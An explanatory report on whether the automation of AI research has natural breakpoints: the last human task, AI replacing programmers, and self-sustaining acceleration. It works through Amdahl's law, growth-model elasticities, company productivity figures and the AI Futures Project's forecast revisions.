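# Natural breakpoints in the automation of AI research

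## What a natural breakpoint would be, and why one is wanted

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that people used to do in developing new AI systems. Leading companies now hand much of their programming and a growing part of their experiments to AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that people may understand and control less of the research, and that faster progress may leave them less time to respond to its results. Several developers have promised stronger safeguards once automation goes far enough. That point is hard to define because AI takes over research task by task, so any threshold risks being arbitrary.

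A natural breakpoint would be a point on that curve where AI progress starts to behave differently, rather than an arbitrary threshold. The main candidates are when AI automates the last task that needs people, when it can replace human programmers, and when software progress becomes self-sustaining.

### How a model is made and what AI already does

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, starts as a collection of ideas, such as a change to the network's structure or a new source of training data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages. Researchers think of ideas and rank them. They design experiments, which largely means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run the experiments, often across many machines that somebody has to watch for failures. Then they analyse the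 results, which feed the next round of ideas. Successful ideas go into a large training run, and evaluations measure what the model can do. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of its own use of AI agents, that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a finer map. It lists more than sixty tasks in six phases and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still leads the work and AI speeds up parts of it. At 4, AI completes most of the task and the person corrects and approves the result. So even "the share of tasks automated" depends on which rating someone chooses to count as automated.

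Engineering has been automated faster than the setting of research direction. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

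Claude agents worked on a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Success rates vary within engineering too. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March.

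### Share, uplift and speed

People discussing these figures tend to conflate three quantities. The first is the share of research tasks that AI performs. The second is uplift, or how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. The third is the overall speed of AI progress, meaning how quickly new models become more capable or how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

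Anthropic's figures show how widely these can differ. Claude writes four fifths of the company's merged code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated their own uplift at about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. None of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because research also depends on other inputs, such as chips for experiments. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

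A further number, the time horizon, is often used in place of all three. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In the best-known series, maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the time horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The doubling time has shortened from seven months to roughly four. But a time horizon measures what a model can do on a set of test tasks, and real research is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those that companies observed in their own work. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

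A hypothetical laboratory shows how the three quantities are related. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the researchers' work without taking any human time, and the researchers spread the hours they save over the remaining work. Each researcher then produces 1/(1 − *f*) times as much as before. Suppose also that half of the laboratory's progress used to come from its researchers and half from buying more chips, and that AI does not affect the second half. Progress is then ½ + ½ × 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before.

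| Share of work AI performs | Uplift | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 64% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 67% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 69% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 5.5 |

All three columns rise smoothly. Between a speed of 1.9 and a speed of 2.0, AI takes over two or three more percentage points of the work, and between 2.0 and 2.1 it takes over about two more. This arithmetic gives no reason to draw a line at "twice as fast" rather than at "1.9 times". The formula's only special value is *f* = 1, where no human time remains in the denominator and uplift has no upper limit, which is why the last human task attracts attention.

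Societies live quite well with arbitrary lines such as speed limits and voting ages. But AI developers mostly write their own limits, and they reach them while competing with each other. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as rapidly as they can. A company that reaches its own line at 2.0 has every incentive to decide that the line should have been 2.5, and nobody can prove it wrong, whereas a natural breakpoint would be harder to dismiss.

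### A jump, a kink or a change of regime

A breakpoint could be a jump in the level of progress, in which a single discovery yields a model several generations ahead of its predecessor.

A breakpoint could also be a kink, where the level stays continuous but the slope changes abruptly. Anthropic's record of code merged per engineer has two kinks. The line is flat from 2021 to 2024, turns upward in 2025 when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and steepens in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. Both kinks have identifiable causes, unlike a round-number threshold. But they are kinks in the volume of code, and any resulting kinks in the progress of models may be weaker.

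A change of regime, from progress that fades to progress that reinforces itself, is harder to see and matters more. Describing it requires the economic concept of elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input grows by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI research using algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher when training a model of given ability takes less computing power. A higher *A* affects the flow of further improvements by two routes. It makes the next improvement harder or easier to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps with the search. Multiplying the elasticities along each route gives the strength of that route, and adding the two strengths gives a total elasticity, *E*. This is the percentage by which the flow of improvements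 rises when *A* rises by 1%. When the number of people and chips is constant, *E* determines how the growth rate of *A* changes. If *E* is below one, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *E* is exactly one, *A* grows exponentially at a constant rate. If *E* is above one, each advance raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

With a constant *E*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* raised to the power *E* − 1. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory with *E* at 0.9 is growing at 79% of its original rate, and one with *E* at 1.1 is growing at 126%. After a thousandfold gain, the figures are about 50% and 200%. The two laboratories are on opposite sides of the breakpoint, but an outsider with noisy data could hardly tell them apart for quite a while. A laboratory can cross the breakpoint without a jump in either its level of progress or its growth rate. Forethought's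 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly argues that runaway software progress requires no discontinuous leap in capability.

The new regime may also be temporary. AI may speed up only some parts of model training, and those parts can improve only so far. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary speedup a growth spurt. They give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips, whose efficiency can at most double if it starts at 50%.

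### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good claimed that such a regime exists, before there was any system that could test the claim. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's later essay on the singularity, which The Decoder carries, also quotes Good's proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and his forecast that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

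Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new machine will be, or how much harder the next step will be. Cunningham and colleagues object that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input becomes a bottleneck. In the terms above, Good showed that a feedback loop would exist but assumed that *E* would exceed one. Good also required superiority in everything, when the loop needs only superiority at AI research. It may need even less. Epoch AI notes that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers a large uplift.

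The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues say the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it and plausibly coined it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance. Usage has loosened a good deal since. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds "self-improvement" applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct research autonomously.

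Definitions of the whole process differ just as widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as any process in which AI helps with its own research and development, producing better AI that helps more. By that definition, it has already begun. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which no system has yet done. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system to help produce a successor that makes further improvements more efficiently, with these gains continuing along a sequence of systems. Confirming that would require observing several generations.

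Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is under way. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set the phrase aside and define four narrower terms. The right-hand column below adds whether each term identifies a specific point.

| Term | Meaning | A point on the curve? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | A system's outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow | No; AI has had them for a long time |
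| R&D automatability | AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Yes, though people may still hold the jobs |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to accelerate progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs | Yes, a change of regime |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Only in the equations |

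People most often confuse the second and third rows. A company could automate all of its research and still have its progress fade if *E* stayed below one. It could also reach self-sustaining acceleration while people were still doing some of the work.

### Four tests for a candidate

A point used as a safety threshold has to exist independently of convention, so that two observers with different tolerances for risk should put it in the same place. "Twice as fast" does not meet this requirement, but an elasticity of one does, at least in theory, because the growth rate responds in opposite directions above and below one.

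Risk also has to change at a natural breakpoint, and the mathematics of growth does not guarantee that it will. Loss of oversight depends mainly on how much of the research AI performs, while loss of time depends on how fast progress goes, so the two dangers can arrive at different points. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight research needs and what it gets. Automation can widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by freeing researchers from routine tasks to do more checking. A breakpoint in the growth equations could therefore leave the gap unchanged.

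Someone must also be able to locate the breakpoint in units that a company or a regulator can measure. Chan and colleagues warn that benchmark scores can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Self-sustaining acceleration is even harder to locate. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for one of the elasticities in their condition for it, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and can only work out how large that elasticity would have to be for the condition to hold.

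Finally, people must be able to recognise the crossing in time to act. Toner and colleagues found workshop participants divided between those who expected automation to compound and those who expected it to plateau, and each camp could explain away evidence that favoured the other. Figures on how companies use AI internally reflect real work but lag behind capability. The amount of warning needed depends on the response. Three months would be enough to tighten access to a model, but far too little to negotiate a verified pause among laboratories in several countries.

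## Automating the last task that needs people

The usual argument for treating the last human task as a natural breakpoint comes from the computer engineering principle that a process can go only as fast as its slowest parts allow. If AI did nearly all of the research, human speed would still limit progress until people had nothing left to do. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on an unlimited supply of AI labour. With a limited supply, the breakpoint can disappear.

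### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose a job takes one hour, and a new tool works *s* times faster than the old one on a share *p* of that hour. The tool cuts that part of the job from *p* to *p*/*s*. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as it did before. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

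speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − *p*). This is the same formula as the uplift in the earlier hypothetical laboratory, where AI's share of the work took no time.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
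| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The right-hand column shows why the last task matters. Automating the final 1% takes a laboratory from being a hundred times as fast to having no limit on its speedup.

The final jump is much smaller in the other columns. If AI works ten times faster than people, automating the last 1% raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10, which a laboratory might not notice. At a hundred times faster, the last 1% doubles the speed-up. So the sharp break at 100% comes from assuming infinite speed, and its size in practice depends on how much work AI can get through.

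### Weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that every task requires a fixed amount of work. Research is more flexible, since a team short of good ideas can run more experiments on mediocre ones and still find something. Economists measure how easily one task can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. Between zero and one, they are complements, so extra work on one task can partly make up for a shortage of another but never replace it. Above one, they are substitutes, and a laboratory could do without some of them.

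*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds this into a model of how an economy finds new ideas. The flow of new ideas depends on existing ideas and on a bundle of research tasks with σ below one. Machines do some of the tasks and researchers do the rest. As the economy grows, machines become plentiful while researchers stay scarce, so the supply of researchers eventually determines how fast new ideas arrive.

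In this model, the effect of automation on growth depends on whether automation continues. If machines take over a few more tasks and then stop, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks and produce more ideas, but in the standard case the long-run growth rate returns to its earlier level. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the growth rate stays higher, even with a fixed staff, because the same people concentrate on an ever smaller set of tasks.

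Full automation differs in kind from partial automation because the flow of new ideas no longer depends on researchers, only on machines and existing ideas. More ideas make the economy richer, a richer economy builds more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If existing ideas also help with finding new ones, the growth rate rises so fast that output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. Real output can't become infinite, but the result does mean that growth enters a different regime.

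This result depends on complementarity. When σ equals one, Aghion and colleagues show that growth can explode with only half of the tasks automated, if output responds strongly enough to new ideas. They also doubt that full automation would always be enough. If good ideas are running out, AI may be a better fisherman, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond". Some essential input may also be hard to improve, whoever works on it. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power stations, which are limited by the laws of thermodynamics, have improved only modestly.

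Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that limit the rest "weak links". In their model of the American economy, even if output were infinite on every task but one, total output would be no higher than the output of that one task. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, a low value that makes the links very weak. Infinitely productive machines on 95% of tasks would then multiply total output by 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), or about 3.6.

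The gain from automating 95% of the work is so small because the calculation holds work on the other 5% constant. If everyone whose job disappeared moved to the remaining tasks, each of those would have twenty times as many people, and output would rise about 72-fold. Most of the gain therefore comes from people changing jobs, which Amdahl's law assumes they can do. A laboratory whose programmers make poor research directors would see a gain between the two figures.

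Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some essential task is never automated. Jones and Tonetti say this explosion happens only when the last weak links are automated.

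In their middle case, though, the share of tasks that people do falls towards zero but never reaches it, and growth still explodes at the computer industry's pace. So explosive growth may not require automating the last task, as long as the human share keeps shrinking.

The simulations also show how little warning there might be. At the slower pace, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that will always leave 3% of tasks to people. That timescale is for a whole economy, and AI research could move far faster. But the same difficulty would arise, because the tasks that distinguish the two cases are the ones nobody has yet tried to automate.

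### When AI labour is the limit

In these models, machines eventually become so plentiful that people are the only constraint. But a laboratory has a limited number of chips, and every task it automates needs some of them. Tadepalli (2026) models both constraints in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A laboratory has *L* researchers and a quantity *X* of AI research labour, measured as the number of researchers needed to do the same work. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Research capacity is the most the laboratory can produce by dividing its researchers and AI labour among the tasks.

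Since the tasks are complements, the best plan spreads effort evenly within each group. Each automated task gets *X*/α of AI labour and each human task gets *L*/(1 − α) of human labour. At first each automated task gets more labour than each human task, and people do only what AI can't. As α rises, AI labour spreads over more tasks and people concentrate on fewer, until the two amounts are equal at α = *X*/(*L* + *X*). If α rises further, some people go back to helping with tasks that AI could do, every task gets the same effort, and capacity is *L* + *X*.

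Two ceilings follow from this. Capacity can never exceed *L* + *X*, because nobody else is available to work. It also can't exceed

*L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

which is what the laboratory would produce with unlimited AI labour and people still doing their share. At σ = 0 this second ceiling is *L*/(1 − α), which is Amdahl's limit again. A higher σ raises it steeply, since plentiful AI work can then make up for some of the missing human work.

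The table gives the research capacity of a laboratory with 99 times as much AI labour as human labour (*X* = 99*L*) for three values of σ. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, and Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | *L* | *L* | *L* |
| 50% | 2*L* | 2.7*L* | 5.5*L* |
| 80% | 5*L* | 10*L* | 32*L* |
| 90% | 10*L* | 26*L* | 68*L* |
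| 95% | 20*L* | 62*L* | 91*L* |
| 99% | 100*L* | 100*L* | 100*L* |
| 100% | 100*L* | 100*L* | 100*L* |

Automating the last 1% of tasks adds nothing in any column, whereas Amdahl's law makes the gain from this step infinite. At 99%, people and AI labour are in balance, with 100*L* of effort on every task. If a new model learns the remaining 1%, the laboratory has no spare AI labour to put on it. It can swap AI labour and people between tasks, but each task still gets 100*L* of effort.

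With less AI labour, the curve flattens sooner. If *X* is only three times *L*, the crossover comes at 75%, and automating the last quarter of the tasks has no immediate effect on capacity.

Nobody knows which of these laboratories is realistic. Forethought expects that the chips used to train the first fully capable AI researcher could afterwards run enough copies to match millions of top human researchers. It also considers a less favourable case, in which AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. For a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, the crossover is at 75% if AI does the work of 3,000 people and at 99.98% if it does the work of five million. Whether the last few tasks matter on the day AI learns them depends on the price of running the model rather than on the tasks themselves.

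Full automation still makes a difference, but it appears later. AI labour grows as companies buy chips and models become cheaper to run. The next table holds automation at 99% and lets *X* grow.

| AI research labour | 99% automated, σ near 0 | 99% automated, σ = 0.61 | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99*L* | 100*L* | 100*L* | 100*L* |
| 999*L* | 100*L* | 958*L* | 1,000*L* |
| 9,999*L* | 100*L* | 7,800*L* | 10,000*L* |
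| 99,999*L* | 100*L* | 39,500*L* | 100,000*L* |

Any fixed share of human tasks eventually becomes the limit, and σ determines how long that takes. With σ near zero, a laboratory that keeps 1% of its tasks for people stops at 100*L*, and further tenfold increases in AI labour add nothing. With σ at 0.61, the laboratory loses only 4% of its potential to the human tasks in the second row, about a fifth in the third, and more than half by the fourth. It can never get beyond about 134,000*L*.

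Tadepalli shows that, in the long run, research capacity grows at the rate of the AI labour supply or of the ceiling set by the human tasks, whichever is slower. That ceiling keeps rising as long as the human share of tasks keeps shrinking. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if people always had some tasks to do, provided that the labour supply and the ceiling both rise fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Conversely, a laboratory that automated everything but never got any more AI labour would stay at *L* + *X* for ever.

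Full automation therefore looks more like the removal of a future obstacle than like a jump or a kink. It removes the limit that the supply of human labour could eventually place on a company's progress, so the only remaining limits are the supply of AI labour and anything the model omits, such as chips for experiments.

The flat stretch at the end of the first table is open to a serious objection. Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, so AI that does a task brilliantly counts as a larger amount of AI doing it adequately. That may be close enough for debugging, but many mediocre judgements about which research direction to pursue may not add up to one good one. If choosing a direction is the last task to be automated, and AI is far better at it than any person, research could speed up sharply at that point. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out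 an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The table's result applies to AI that takes over the last task at roughly human standard.

### How much of the acceleration comes earlier

Even where the last task matters, much of the acceleration may be over by the time AI can do it. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave the best-known version of this argument, about AI's effect on the world as a whole. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. That version would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast as the better one would. The acceleration should therefore be well under way when the most powerful system arrives. Christiano's test for such a "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

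"Slow" is a misleading word for this. If partial automation already speeds up progress, the world is further ahead on every date before the final system arrives. One heading in the essay, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side of this dispute against Yudkowsky. Christiano later took over that side, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

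Forethought reasons similarly about AI research. Companies will almost certainly have AI that can do most research tasks before it can do all of them. People will then spend their time on the remaining tasks, so software progress should speed up considerably before full automation. Forethought still expects a large change around full automation. It puts the current doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and guesses that the extra labour would shorten this to a month or two. But that guess compares full automation with today, so it doesn't show how much of the change would come from the final few tasks.

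Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit overall output, are gone, which delays the large gains. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. If research is like that, years of impressive automation could have disappointing effects, with most of the gain coming when the last few tasks are automated.

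The two sides disagree mainly about σ. In the laboratory with 99 times as much AI labour as human labour, capacity reaches 100*L* once AI can do every task. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity is already two thirds of that if σ is 0.61, as Christiano would expect, but about a quarter if σ is 0.3 and only a tenth if σ is near zero.

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli's 0.61 comes from an economic model by Epoch AI, and comparable models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, which is a very different question from whether more experiments can make up for worse ideas. Tadepalli allows for anything between 0 and 0.83, a range that includes both Christiano's view and Jones's.

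Even a very low σ doesn't imply that the gain comes suddenly. Suppose tasks combine in fixed proportions, AI labour is abundant, and AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year. The human share falls to 50%, then 25%, then 12.5%, and never reaches zero. Capacity, which is *L*/(1 − α), doubles every year. It rises very steeply as the automated share approaches 100%, but over time it grows exponentially at a steady rate, without any break.

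For a cliff to appear over time, the last tasks would have to be automated at about the same time. That could happen if they all required one missing ability, such as judging which results to trust, and a single new model acquired it. How much research tasks depend on shared abilities is an empirical question that the growth models can't answer. In Tadepalli's model and in Jones and Tonetti's, better technology drives automation, so the pace of automation is an output of the model. But both assume a smooth formula for how much harder each further task is to automate, which rules out the last tasks suddenly being automated together.

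Jones points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but bring its risks sooner, because breaking one link can be enough to do damage. AI that is superhuman only at software engineering would leave most of the economy's weak links in place, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. A safeguard that took effect only when the last research task was automated would come late for this kind of risk.

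### Finding the last task

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. As Claude began to write most of the company's code, human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic reports that employees working with its models also come up with ideas for far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. In both cases, AI sped up one stage and work piled up at the next.

The review bottleneck gives a rough check on the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024. People could still be reading every line at their 2024 pace only if reading took less than an eighth of their time in 2024. Otherwise, they must be reading faster, reading less of the code, or leaving some of it to somebody else.

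Claude does some of the code review. An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase and looks for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

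Code review shows that whether a task "needs people" can be a matter of judgement. Nothing technical prevents a company from letting AI approve its own code tomorrow. The company keeps people in the process because it doesn't yet trust the result enough. Two laboratories with the same model could disagree about whether review still needs people, and the less careful one would reach "full automation" first. This makes full automation an awkward safety threshold, because the last human task may well be a check on the AI, and a company could remove the bottleneck by dropping the check.

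Automation also creates work for people. Before 2025, hardly anyone at an AI company spent the day directing a group of coding agents or checking whether an agent's experiment had measured the right thing. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally long tasks and automates 90 of them. People are left with a tenth of the old workload, so research can go up to ten times faster. If supervising the AI adds ten more human tasks of the same length, people have twenty to do, and the limit falls to five times faster. Aghion and colleagues mention a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, so the automated share stays constant.

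Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem through their definition of a task. They admit that "repair the computer" was not always a task, but they count such things as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. By the same reasoning, supervising agents is a new procedure for the old task of checking the work. The list of tasks is then fixed and has a last item. But the items become very broad, and AI can do most of "checking the work" for years without doing all of it.

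A finer list creates the opposite problem. Epoch AI's catalogue has just over sixty tasks. Tadepalli describes an Anthropic list that divides the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time it takes, and rates how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only the overall shares, and Tadepalli concludes that no comprehensive list of AI research tasks exists. The last task in Epoch AI's catalogue and the last category on Anthropic's list could be automated years apart.

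Even the total amount of work is uncertain. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them. If the company counts these fixes as research work, AI's share of that work goes up, although no person has handed over a task.

A laboratory could avoid listing tasks by estimating how much capacity an extra researcher adds. In Tadepalli's formula, with *X* at 99*L* and σ at 0.61, one more researcher adds as much as about 51 researchers' worth of AI labour when AI can do 90% of the tasks, but only as much as one researcher's worth when AI can do 99%. The laboratory could look for this convergence in its own output as people join, leave or change teams. It would find when human researchers stop being scarce, which can be well before they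 have nothing left to do.

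## AI that can replace human programmers

A company can imagine doing without its programmers more easily than it can list every research task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built its predictions around the point where AI could replace a company's programmers. The group first treated that point as the trigger of an intelligence explosion, but programming plays a smaller part in its later models.

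### From the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of the next few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario become good enough in 2027 to boost AI research substantially, and the resulting intelligence explosion reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The milestone in that forecast was the "superhuman coder", an AI that can match, without human help, the productivity of an imaginary AI company in which every programmer is as good as the best one, works thirty times faster, and has thirty copies. That company would do 900 times as much programming work as it would without the speedup and the copies.

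A company could do without its programmers long before that. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore switched to a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the model, an Automated Coder using 5% of a present-day company's computing power would get as much coding done alone as the company's human programmers would without AI.

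Basing the definition on a company's choice avoids the problems with counting tasks, such as deciding whether directing a group of agents counts as coding or how to weigh a thousand easy fixes against one hard one. The company compares having people without AI to having AI without people, and the comparison includes everything that affects output. AI could write 99% of the code and still fail this test if the product needed work in the last 1% that only people could do.

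Under this definition, the Automated Coder could arrive without any programmers losing their jobs. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that programmers would be working about twenty times faster with AI than without it when the milestone is reached. Suppose that programmers alone produce one unit of software, AI alone also produces one, and the two together produce twenty. The company would then be indifferent between losing its programmers and losing its AI, but it would keep both, because losing either would reduce its output by 95%. AI alone might well produce more than one unit by then, but the definition doesn't require it.

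The choice can also shift for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not personally written any code for about five months. As programmers get out of practice, going back to people alone becomes less attractive. The result also depends on the chosen allowance of computing power. A slightly weaker model might qualify if the allowance were 10% instead of 5%.

### Coding, research taste and rapid progress

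In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, the first of three stages extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate, until AI could replace a company's programmers. The model then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips, investment or hiring, which would delay the milestone, and for AI's own help with research, which would bring it forward. The AI Futures Project also expects the trend to curve upwards, because AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

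The second stage concerns research taste, meaning skill in choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Automated coding lets a company run experiments sooner, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all the coding and has taste equal to that of the company's best human researcher. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

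In the third stage AI does all the research. Improvements in its taste alone could make each doubling of its effect on research speed take less time than the last, if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, taste would improve too slowly for this, and each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get shorter.

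The model uses the same formulas in every stage, so the arrival of the Automated Coder doesn't cause an abrupt change. After that point, hiring no longer limits the supply of programming, but people still decide what to try, and every experiment still needs chips. As chips run short, further gains in coding matter less and less. Extra programmers also get in each other's way, so in the model, having 100 times as many is worth about as much as having the original staff work ten times faster.

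In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years. That leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer, which would be surprisingly high if replacing human programmers were enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

### How the forecasts moved

The table gives the forecasters' median dates, after their own adjustments to the model. Daniel Kokotajlo is the other forecaster who has published dates throughout.

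| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

With each model on its median settings, the December forecast moved AI 2027's date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Corrections to the model contributed more to this delay than anything the group had learned about AI in the meantime. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so doubling the research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much intermediate AI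 systems would help. New estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower expected growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of chips for experiments each added about a year.

By April, new evidence had begun to move the forecast dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the change mainly to faster progress in coding by agents. Both forecasters had assumed that time horizons doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now chose four months and Lifland four and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the length of tasks that an Automated Coder must complete with 80% reliability from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

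In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what length of task would suffice, or whether any finite length would. Time horizons were also nearing the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least sixteen hours. A later METR assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

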